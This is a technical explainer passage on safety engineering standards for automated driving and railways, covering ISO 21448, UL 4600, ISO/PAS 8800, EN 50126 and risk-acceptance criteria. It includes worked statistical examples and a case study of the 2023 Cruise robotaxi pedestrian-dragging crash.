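ISO 21448 divides all driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

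| Area | Scenarios | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep them that way |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Change the design, then test it under clause 10 |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for them and estimate the remaining risk under clause 11 |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing; there is no need to find them |

Suppose a test car unexpectedly brakes for a sign on a bridge. The scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Once engineers have fixed the classifier and shown that the fix works, the scenario moves to area 1.

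Clause 10 covers conventional testing. Engineers know the scenario, so they can reproduce it, vary the rain or the angle of the sun, and see how the sensors, the planning software and the whole car respond.

Clause 11 is harder because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, so it relies on a statistical argument. If the car drives long enough under conditions like those its customers will meet, and hazardous surprises are rare, then the unlisted scenarios together can't contribute much risk. The standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long tests with fleets of cars. The argument puts an upper limit on the estimated rate of unknown hazards but doesn't identify them.

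The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought developers were unlikely ever to eliminate area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. The study also draws on Koopman and Wagner, who distinguish driving to find new scenarios from driving to demonstrate safety. If demonstration driving keeps revealing unexpected scenarios, the search was incomplete, and more demonstration kilometres won't make up for it.

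Clause 12 requires a review of all the evidence before release, and clause 13 requires monitoring in the field, partly to check whether the estimate of residual risk was right. UL 4600 has safety performance indicators for a similar purpose.

### How far the car must drive

An annex to ISO 21448 works through an acceptance criterion for false braking. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, it requires that the emergency brake cause unintended braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the average distance between such collisions:

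B = M / A

M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The annex recommends using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes the requirement stricter.

In an invented country, vehicles travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, so B is 3 million kilometres. The team adds a safety factor of 2, so it accepts at most one unintended braking per 6 million kilometres (D).

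The annex models these events with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If a car brakes wrongly once in D kilometres on average, the probability that it drives d kilometres without doing so is:

P(no event) = e^(−d/D)

For 95% confidence, a car that only just meets the criterion should have no more than a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−d/D) to 0.05 gives d = 3.0 × D, or 18 million kilometres. For 99% confidence, d is 4.6 × D, or nearly 28 million kilometres.

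If the car does brake wrongly during the test, the team needs a longer distance to support the same claim:

| Unintended brakings during the test | Distance needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 million km |
| 1 | 28.5 million km |
| 2 | 37.8 million km |

The team has to choose one of these rows before the test. If it keeps driving until the results look good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

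One hundred test cars, each covering 60,000 kilometres a year, would need three years to complete the event-free run of 18 million kilometres. Even a system that brakes wrongly only once in 60 million kilometres on average, ten times better than the criterion, would have a 26% chance of at least one such event over that distance.

The formula also works only if the test drives are representative. A fleet that passes the same signs every day can collect millions of kilometres and provide little evidence about signs elsewhere. After a software update, kilometres driven with the old version may not count as evidence for the new one. Developers can argue that the change is irrelevant to braking, but they need evidence for that too.

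Comparing false brakings with collisions is cautious in one respect, because most false brakings don't cause a collision. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is also generous, because the benchmark counts all rear-end collisions, including some that emergency braking can't prevent.

Test distances grow quickly as the driver's role shrinks, and at higher levels of automation the same calculation gives distances too long to drive in practice. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, reviewed ways to reduce the testing effort. They found several promising ones, but all had gaps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

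### The highway chauffeur study

The most detailed public example of a SOTIF analysis is Becker and colleagues' study, which the Volpe center carried out for NHTSA. It covers a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur" that keeps the car in its lane and changes lanes on divided highways. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. The study used the 2019 specification, which formally covered only Levels 1 and 2, and involved no simulation or road tests.

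The analysts used STPA to examine the commands that the system and the driver can give, and found four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road while the system is engaged.
- It changes lanes into an occupied or obstructed space.
- It fails to complete a lane change and stays between lanes.
- The system interferes with a safety-critical system that has higher priority.

An earlier Volpe analysis of lane centering under ISO 26262 had found the lane departure and the interference, as well as an unexpected loss of lane centering. The SOTIF study left out this last hazard because only a fault could cause it. Analyses under the two standards can therefore list mostly the same hazards, even though they cover different causes.

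The analysts looked for "triggering events", the 2019 text's term, by combining known sensor limits with 210 scenario variables, many of them from the US database of fatal crashes. They identified 59 events that involve limits of the system and 22 that involve foreseeable misuse or the interface with the driver. In the first group, 20 events concern the camera, radar, satellite positioning and maps, 35 concern the algorithms, and four concern the system as a whole.

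For example, where lane markings are missing, the system may follow the car in front even if that car is swerving. The tracker may recognise the cab of a truck but not the flatbed trailer behind it. The study proposes 126 example measures, such as checking the leading car's path against landmarks and preventing the system from operating on reversible lanes that lack an adequate barrier.

Some of the 81 entries do not fit the 2022 definitions. "The lane model algorithm may incorrectly determine the edges of features" describes a wrong output, whereas a triggering condition would be whatever on the road causes that output. A tester given an entry like that still has to work out what to put in front of the car to cause the error.

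Becker and colleagues also suggest a formula for a system that can ask a driver for help:

F ≥ P1 × [P2 × P3 + (1 − P2) × P4]

F is the highest acceptable risk. P1 is the probability of meeting a scenario that requires the driver to take over, and P2 is the probability that the system doesn't detect its own mistake and so gives no alert. P3 is the probability that the driver fails to prevent the harm without an alert, and P4 is the probability that the driver fails to prevent it with one.

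A possible benchmark for F, from the study, is 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on US highways. Suppose a driver needs to take over once in 100,000 miles, the system misses 1% of these cases, and drivers fail to take over half the time without an alert and once in 1,000 times with one. If every failure to take over ends in a crash, there will be about 60 crashes per billion miles, which exceeds the benchmark. Perfect responses to alerts would lower this only to 50, but halving the share of cases the system misses would lower it to 35. With these invented figures, the developers should work on the system's ability to recognise its own errors before they improve the warning sound.

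According to the study, data for the four probabilities are not readily available. The benchmark is also uncertain, because it includes only police-recorded crashes and its definition of a highway may not match the system's operational design domain. Road testing alone would take about 70 million crash-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 43 crashes per billion miles.

### What the standard leaves undefined

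ISO 21448 suggests that developers analyse the system's architecture to find insufficiencies, but it prescribes no procedure for tracing a sensor's error through the software to the brakes. It refers to methods such as FMEA and fault trees. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, argues that these methods are poorly suited to the problem. FMEA considers one failure at a time, and fault trees usually treat the basic events as independent, but rain can degrade the camera, the lidar and the road surface at the same time. Teams also tend to do these analyses once, from expert knowledge, although traffic keeps changing.

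Adee proposes a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Experts draw the links, recorded driving data supply the probabilities, and statistical tests are then used to find scenes in which the system fails in ways the diagram doesn't explain. In a trial on lidar-based vehicle detection, the experts' diagram included causes such as occlusion, reflection and weather, and Adee added traffic density after the tests suggested it was a further triggering condition. Finding conditions the experts missed is an advantage over a list from a workshop, but the method needs large amounts of labelled data and is weakest on rare events, which matter most here.

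Another gap concerns time, because a detector that misses a stopped car in one camera frame is no danger if it finds the car in the next. Engineers can work backwards from the collision to find how many consecutive misses are too many. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and should detect an obstacle 60 metres away. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, before braking. At 20 frames per second, the detector can miss 35 frames in a row, ignoring delays in the brakes. The team can test this requirement on the detector alone. A plain error rate would not set such a limit, because 35 scattered misses and 35 consecutive ones count the same.

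Putze and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for defining a hazard by reference to "hazardous behaviour" without defining that term. Explaining it through insufficiencies and triggering conditions would be circular, since their definitions already use it. They propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

They also point out that the standard adds a fourth factor, occurrence, to severity, exposure and controllability without formally defining it. Occurrence is the probability of meeting a triggering condition. For false braking, occurrence is how often the car meets a confusing sign, and exposure is how often another car follows closely. A team can't simply multiply the two if confusing signs are common at roadworks, where traffic is also dense.

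These definitions have legal consequences. According to Putze and colleagues, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires its auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and a German regulation on autonomous driving accepts compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. If a manufacturer and an auditor understand "hazardous behaviour" differently, they may disagree about which events a test should count.

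### Machine-learned components and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 explicitly covers insufficiencies in algorithms based on artificial intelligence. These are hard to analyse because a trained network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples rather than from a written specification. If the examples contain no people in wheelchairs, the effect is like that of an incomplete specification, but reviewers have no document in which to find the gap.

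In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It adds guidance on deriving safety requirements for an AI component, the quality and completeness of its data, protective measures in the surrounding architecture, testing, and the safety argument. Choosing the training data thus becomes part of the safety work. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO 21448 was also first published as a PAS, in 2019.

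A single average score is poor evidence for such a component, because it can hide a weakness in fog or at night. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a lidar detector that meets its performance target overall also meets it under each triggering condition. The answer can be yes, no or undetermined. If it is undetermined, the team needs more independent data. If it is no, the supplier can choose another detection threshold, or the carmaker can restrict the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere. The paper also recommends a separate target for missed objects, since a stricter threshold may discard real cars along with false alarms.

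*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that searches for triggering conditions. It generates simulated scenes, runs the automated system in them and records a triggering condition whenever the system violates a safety constraint. The results serve as evidence in a safety argument that follows ISO/PAS 8800. Because the scenes are simplified layouts, they work well for studying hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages but are of little use for studying glare or a dirty lens.

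### The second edition

According to DIN, the revision of ISO 21448 started on 14 October 2025 and is assigned to the ISO working group on functional safety. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the project page for the second edition, repeats the 2022 description of the standard's purpose and the insufficiencies it covers. It does not indicate whether the working group will define hazardous behaviour or add a method for analysing the architecture.

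## What does UL 4600 require when no human is supervising?

Drivers do a lot of undocumented safety work, such as getting out to look after feeling a bump or waiting until a passenger has both feet on the kerb. Under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the developer can take credit for some of this work through controllability. UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle, so the developer has to explain in a safety case what takes the driver's place.

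### Criteria for an argument

The first edition of UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case and provides criteria for judging it. UL 4600 does not prescribe how to design the vehicle or analyse its hazards. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard, explain the parts of a safety case. The claims answer "What does safe mean?", the arguments explain why the developers think the vehicle is safe, and the evidence is the data.

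The developer must keep a hazard log, but any reasonable method of listing the hazards can be acceptable. One team might use STPA and another might combine a HAZOP with crash statistics. ISO 26262 also leaves the search method open, but it prescribes the classes and the table used to rate the hazards afterwards.

The standard also sets no acceptable level of risk and, according to UL, no pass/fail criteria for safety. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe": the risk that remains after all protective measures is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The developer therefore decides what "safe" means and argues that the vehicle meets that definition. One company might choose half the injury rate of human drivers on the same streets, and another a much weaker target. An assessor can object if the definition is vague or the evidence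 doesn't match it, but the standard provides no number for rejecting a target as too weak.

However, UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item, which the HARA in ISO 26262 never does. Splitting a situation into narrower ones, as in the motorway example, can't lower that total.

The word "item" also covers more than it does in ISO 26262. In the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety. For a robotaxi, these could include the maps, the remote operators and the crew that cleans the sensors. If the vehicle can hand control to a human driver, the standard does not cover the driver's alertness, but it generally covers the vehicle's part in the handover.

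### Prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, which are topics the developer should consider when meeting it. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, describes the collection as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. The article's examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road.

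*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. Developers can't skip a mandatory prompt. They can leave out a required one if it can't apply to their vehicle. For example, a truck that never leaves a mine needs no argument about school buses, but its safety case should explain the omission. Developers can leave out a highly recommended prompt if they give a good reason, and recommended prompts are optional. A pitfall warns about a mistake that safety arguments tend to contain.

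Some of the prompts look like this:

| Subject | What the developer should do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | Add up the risks of the whole item | Highly recommended |
| Risk evaluation | Predict the remaining risk from early warning signs and compare the prediction with what happens later | Highly recommended |
| Evidence that is hard to reproduce | Monitor it with safety performance indicators | Required |
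| Software updates | Consider whether the update also requires new indicators | Required |
| Safety culture | Measure it | Highly recommended |

The prompts on the operational design domain (ODD) cover exceptional conditions and what the vehicle does when it is outside its domain, for instance in sudden fog. The prompts on people cover pedestrians, emergency responders and others on the road. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that the second edition revised the requirements for getting into and out of the vehicle safely. With no driver to notice a coat caught in the door, a driverless taxi needs some way to detect it.

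Some clauses also specify the minimum evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites an example from the voting draft, which required a developer who claims that perception works acceptably to report at least how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The draft didn't specify how low those rates had to be.

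UL calls the prompt lists non-exhaustive and the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The lists contain only what people have already thought of, and streets keep changing. Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, a paper that lists factors for validating autonomous vehicles, also thought that no such list was likely to be complete. A team that treated the lists as complete could tick every entry and stop looking, so UL expects developers to add items for their own vehicle and ODD.

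### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 driverless taxis in a city centre. One entry in its hazard log is that a taxi moves off while a person is touching it or lying under it. The corresponding part of the safety case, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this city centre, the hazard occurs at most once in 40 million starts. |
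| Argument | The taxi tracks everyone who comes near it and does not start until they are clear. After a collision, it stays where it is until a remote operator has checked the camera images. |
| Evidence | In 1,200 test starts with dummies beside, in front of and under the taxi, it never moved off. Street observations show that someone is in contact with a taxi at one start in 100,000. |
| Open doubt | The sensors can't see the road under the floor. A collision could throw a person there without the taxi recognising what kind of collision it was. |

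The claim follows from the evidence by simple arithmetic. If 1,200 trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,200, or 1 in 400, with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the frequency of contact gives the claim:

1/400 × 1/100,000 = 1/40,000,000

If each taxi starts from standstill 200 times a day, the fleet makes 73 million starts a year, so the claim allows nearly two such events a year. Whether the company may accept that rate depends on how its own safety case defines "safe".

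The open doubt reveals a weakness in the calculation, which assumes that the tests with dummies represent the situations in which people end up against or under a taxi. If most of those situations follow a collision, which can leave a person where the sensors detect people poorly, the figure of 1 in 400 may be far too low.

According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the independent assessor, who may be a company employee, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. For this fragment, the assessor would check that the hazard log entry leads to the claim, that the test report exists and is for the software version on the taxis, and that the company has dealt with the relevant prompts. The assessor should also ask who is responsible for the open doubt and why the company thinks it can launch before resolving it.

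The developer carries out the substantive technical review as part of its self-assessment, using expertise within the development team. The independent assessor would not normally repeat the tests with dummies or decide whether two events a year are tolerable. The assessor reports how far the safety case conforms to the standard, but doesn't have to disclose what the safety case contains. The company receives no special certification and doesn't have to announce the result, so passengers may never hear of the unresolved doubt.

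### Safety performance indicators

Once the taxis are on the road, the company can find out whether its assumptions were right. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. Each SPI sets a threshold for something the company measures and is linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

For example, the company could use the taxis' cameras to count how often someone is in contact with a taxi when it is about to start. Its safety case assumes this happens in one start in 100,000. If the fleet's data show one in 10,000, the same evidence supports only a claim of one event in 4 million starts, or about 18 a year. The count is a leading indicator because it can reveal the problem before an accident. A lagging indicator counts the events themselves. Here it would count any start that hits or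 drags a person, with a threshold of zero. Ratiu and colleagues, most of them from the Volkswagen group, note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

The developer then has to act on the data. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it investigates the root cause of each violation and changes the safety case and its indicators, the operation of the fleet, the vehicle itself, or more than one of these. Restricting operation could mean lower speeds, a smaller area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. In the hazard log, the company would replace the old contact frequency with the new one, reopen the entry and reassess the risk. It would add a new entry for any kind of event that nobody had foreseen. The developer also has to link the data to the vehicle configuration that produced them.

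An SPI that stays within its threshold doesn't prove its claim, because the claim can be wrong in a way nobody is measuring. Ratiu and colleagues also object that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator, that a warning may come too late to prevent an accident, and that engineers may not find the cause in time. They propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the indicators. One would flag any accident that happened without a warning from the lower-level indicators, which would mean that the set has a gap. The idea is sensible, but this meta-SPI reveals the gap only after the accident, and they present it as a starting point and do not test it on a fleet.

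### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

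Cruise (2024) commissioned two investigation reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed them with a California regulator. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The two reports explain in detail what the taxi did, but they don't evaluate Cruise's safety processes, so they can't show whether its hazard analysis had covered this case.

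Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Just before the impact, the lidar detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the taxi. The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error caused the software to reject that position. The taxi stopped only after a monitor detected abnormal wheel movement caused by the trapped pedestrian.

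This is the hazard in the invented fragment, and the open doubt describes almost exactly what went wrong. I wrote the fragment knowing about the crash, and a team in 2022 might not have thought of this hazard. UL 4600 would still have given that team some help. Its definition of the item would have included the map and the remote operators in the analysis, and a reviewer could have questioned the idea that pulling over after a crash is safe. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable stop.

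Cruise made the taxis pull over because a stationary taxi blocks traffic and can delay emergency vehicles. But its remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

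It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's report that it could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but according to Exponent's summary the collision may have been unavoidable. The taxi was travelling at 8.2 metres per second and she was 6.6 metres away. By a rough calculation, braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 4.2 metres, leaving just under 0.3 seconds for the software and the brakes to react. The taxi took about 0.5 seconds to send its first braking command.

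Information from the crash also travelled slowly, and an SPI is useless if the people who see a violation can't get it to the engineers. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona had seen and heard some of what happened, yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor. The first company-wide message that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath came more than six hours later. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise spoke to the remote operators until an internal review weeks afterwards.

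Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 copies of the driverless software, later estimated that such a collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but 950 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year. Cruise planned to expand, so it needed to log this hazard and fix it.

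There were also less serious warnings. NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians after two crash reports, and identified two public reports of the vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. A leading indicator could have counted such events, but they concern how the taxis approached pedestrians and would not have exposed the mistake in the pullover software.

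Cruise changed the software through the recall, but by then California had suspended its driverless permits, largely because Cruise had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. GM eventually shut Cruise down, as *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts. A better safety case could have prevented the dragging, but it would not have made Cruise's managers more open with regulators.

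### A well-formed argument can still be wrong

Suppose Cruise had submitted this argument in 2022: "After a collision, the taxi moves out of traffic, because a stationary vehicle may cause a second crash." It could have cited hundreds of successful pullovers, each traceable to a test report. An auditor who checked only structure and traceability might have found nothing wrong with the argument. Since the developer defines "safe", a false argument can also appear to meet the company's own target.

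Koopman accepts part of this objection. He told Mobility Engineering Technology that compliance doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will never crash, and that "acceptably safe" means a low but nonzero loss rate. In his view, the standard regulates how a company explains that its vehicle is safe, but lets the company choose the technology. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the UL panel, said that nobody can simply pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it. He valued it for forcing developers to assemble their argument in a structured way.

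The standard's supporters also argue that its prompts and pitfalls make known problems harder to overlook, and that the self-assessment is supposed to examine the technical content. They add that SPIs can expose false claims that these checks miss, and that UL can add what the industry learns to later editions.

These answers are only partly convincing. Self-assessment depends on the people who have the most to lose from a delay. SPIs work mainly after deployment, when pedestrians who never agreed to take part bear the risk of a wrong claim. New editions have also been slow. In his FAQ, Koopman expected an update every year or two, but the current edition dates from March 2023, seven months before the Cruise crash, so its prompts can't include lessons from that crash. Koopman also had a stake in the standard's success, as its main technical contributor and as chief technology officer of Edge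 Case Research when the standard came out.

Still, if every vehicle had to pass a fixed test instead, a taxi could brake perfectly for every dummy on the test track and later drag someone after an unusual crash. A written safety case at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge. In the fragment, an outsider could dispute the figure of one contact in 100,000 starts, or ask for trials in which a dummy hits the taxi before it stops. But outsiders can do that only if the company shows them the safety case, which UL 4600 doesn't require.

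### ISO/TS 5083 and the UN rules

ISO published a related technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, in 2025. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) compares the two. UL 4600 concentrates on the safety case and whether its argument covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the processes around them, while ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on the engineering. It gives principles for designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system, along with risk criteria and validation metrics. It also covers monitoring after deployment and the safety case, which should demonstrate acceptable safety for a specific feature in a specific environment.

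The ISO document also covers cybersecurity, whereas UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most of the details to other standards. Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using both documents. That makes sense for the taxi company, which could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the trials with dummies and UL 4600 to check whether its argument is missing anything.

Both documents are voluntary, but the United Nations rules on automated driving systems, negotiated by governments, give the safety case a legal role. In the version for countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, the manufacturer has to present a safety case for the authority to examine. The authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. In the taxi company's case, someone outside the firm could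 then question the open doubt before the service would carry any passengers.

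## How does EN 50126 divide hazard analysis between railway and supplier?

Under UL 4600, one company defines "safe" and then argues that its own vehicle meets the definition. European railways usually divide this work between two organisations. The railway decides which risks it can accept, and the supplier of the train or signalling shows that its design stays within those limits. The work is divided because the railway knows how crowded its platforms are and whether staff watch the doors, while the supplier knows what could go wrong inside the brake computer.

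### The hourglass model

CENELEC draws this division as an hourglass in the second part of EN 50126.

| Part of the hourglass | Responsible | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half: risk assessment | Railway duty holder | Define the system, identify hazards and their consequences, decide which risks are acceptable |
| Neck: system requirements | Interface between the two | List the hazards and the safety requirements that follow from them |
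| Lower half: hazard control | Supplier | Analyse causes, search the design for further hazards, demonstrate that it meets the requirements |
| Return path | Supplier, then railway | Report additional hazards and conditions of use, revise the risk assessment |

The railway duty holder is the company that runs the trains or manages the track. In the upper half, its analysts treat the new system as a black box wherever possible, looking only at its functions and at what could go wrong at its boundary. For the train at the platform, they would write "the train moves while a door is open", whatever kind of brakes the train will have. ISO 26262 similarly stops a team from counting on built-in safety mechanisms before it has set the ASIL.

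CENELEC uses the term "hazard analysis" only for the lower half, where the supplier's analysts trace each hazard to its causes in the design and check whether one cause could defeat several protections at once. They can leave out most human behaviour because the railway has already covered drivers, dispatchers and operating rules in the upper half.

This simplifies the supplier's work but can leave gaps where a hazard involves both parties. Suppose a driver releases the brake because the cab display is confusing. The supplier is responsible for the display and the railway for the driver, and each may assume that the other has analysed the mistake. CENELEC asks every project to assign responsibilities unambiguously to prevent this. If several suppliers work on different systems, the railway has to organise hazard control across all of them.

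The railway may also hire a supplier to do the risk assessment, provided the supplier has documented competence to consider the whole operation. The railway should still accept the results itself.

The division lets suppliers reuse their work. CENELEC distinguishes safety cases for a generic product (such as a brake computer for any train), a generic application (such as metro trains) and a specific application (such as one railway line). A new project can rely on an earlier independent assessment of the brake computer, but the specific line always needs its own assessment.

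The division of work between railway and supplier predates the hourglass model. In CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), a report on allocating safety integrity, the railway authority's task ended once it had specified the system's performance and a tolerable rate for each hazard. The IEC (2025) has adopted the hourglass model in IEC 62278-2, an international standard derived from EN 50126, so the model now also applies outside Europe.

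### Two searches for hazards

The railway searches for hazards before anyone has designed the system, so it can find only those that come from the system's functions, operation and surroundings. Once there is a design, the supplier looks for the causes of the hazards on the railway's list and for new hazards that the design introduces.

In the icy gradient example, the railway could list "the train moves while a door is open" without knowing anything about the brakes, but it could not list "the software treats locked wheels as a standstill" because the software did not exist yet. If the supplier adds a battery to keep the brake computer running during a power cut, the battery may catch fire, a hazard that did not exist when the railway made its list.

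The supplier's findings reopen the risk assessment in three cases:

- The supplier finds an additional hazard at the level of its system, such as the battery fire.
- The design is safe only with a new operating rule, for example that staff test the brakes every day.
- The design can't meet its safety targets without further protection outside it, such as screen doors along the platform edge.

The supplier can't settle any of these alone. It doesn't know whether staff have time for a daily test, and it can't build screen doors on a platform it doesn't own. But if it finds a new cause of a hazard already on the list, it can deal with that cause on its own, as long as the design still meets the requirement.

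The return path depends on suppliers reporting what they find. They have reason to hesitate because reopening the assessment can delay a project and start an argument about who pays.

### How complete the list must be

CENELEC accepts that analysts will miss some hazards beyond current knowledge, and it doesn't ask them to "catalogue every trivial hazard". They should compare their results with accident records where worthwhile.

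The limit of current knowledge is realistic, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. One operator may know of a hazard that another has never heard of. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which makes a process much like the hourglass mandatory for significant changes to a railway, has a somewhat firmer test. A competent team with wide-ranging expertise must systematically identify all "reasonably foreseeable" hazards. Under this test, a team's inexperience would hardly excuse it for missing a hazard well known elsewhere.

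The regulation is also stricter about trivial hazards. The team may stop analysing a hazard if its risk is so small that no further safety measure would be reasonable, but must still enter the hazard in the hazard log and justify the decision. It must also consider whether these risks together stay below a defined share of the total risk. The Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator, gives a paper cut and a meteorite impact as examples in its guidance, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018), and considers it unlikely that a team will screen out many hazards this way.

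### Three ways to accept a risk

Both the standard and the regulation offer three principles for deciding that a risk is acceptable. A project can use different principles for different hazards, or combine them for one hazard.

The first is to follow a code of practice, meaning written rules that control the hazard when applied correctly. For fire on board, this could be the European standard on fire protection in railway vehicles. Under the regulation, the code must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the project must justify it to the independent assessor. It must also be relevant to the hazard. If the system complies, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. The code becomes a safety requirement in the hazard log.

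A project can also compare the new system with a reference system, an existing system with an acceptable safety record. The reference system must still qualify for approval today and have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings. If the new system matches the reference system, the hazards that the reference system covers are closed, but if it deviates, the project has to show that the new system is at least as safe.

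The Office of Rail and Road warns that a good service record alone is unlikely to prove that a high-integrity system is safe enough, because such systems must fail so rarely. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, by the same calculation used earlier for test drives. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would take 600 years to accumulate those hours. The new system therefore also has to follow the old one's safety requirements, including its redundancy and development processes.

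Analysts use explicit risk estimation for hazards that neither of the other principles covers. They estimate, in words or numbers, how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compare the result with a criterion. The hazard can be closed only when the estimated risk meets that criterion, and the measures that make the risk acceptable go into the log.

*Checklist for evaluation of a Project Hazard Record* (O'Sullivan, 2021) shows how the first two principles save work. The Irish rail regulator, which uses the checklist, wants every hazard log to name the principle applied to each hazard, but it requires estimates of likelihood and severity only for hazards assessed by explicit estimation.

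A hazard can thus be closed without anyone estimating its risk. This is sensible for familiar technology, where a code may contain decades of experience, but riskier when the context has changed. For example, rules for train doors may assume that a driver looks along the platform before departure, so a driverless train can comply with every clause without anyone checking the platform. Checking that the code is relevant, as required, should reveal this problem, but only if someone remembers why the rule was written.

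### ALARP, GAME and MEM

An informative annex to EN 50126-2 describes three criteria that analysts can use for an explicit estimate. ISO 21448 lists the same criteria, with GAMAB in place of GAME.

The British approach is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Sutherland and James (2016), in *Engineering Safety Management Hazard Management Procedure*, written for London's Crossrail project, explain that ALARP has no threshold below which a risk is automatically acceptable. The project has to show that no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk remains. It can compare a measure's cost with the harm it would prevent, but it can't rely on that comparison alone.

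GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent", compares the new system with an existing one as a whole, so a lower risk in one place can offset a higher risk elsewhere.

Analysts usually put minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), the lowest natural death rate of any age group, at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. The usual limit for a new technical system is one-twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

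The criteria can give different answers because MEM sets the same limit everywhere, GAME is strict where the existing railway is very safe, and ALARP depends on what further protection would cost. The railway can't choose one just because it is convenient, since the regulation requires criteria based on EU legislation or on national rules that the country has notified to the EU.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

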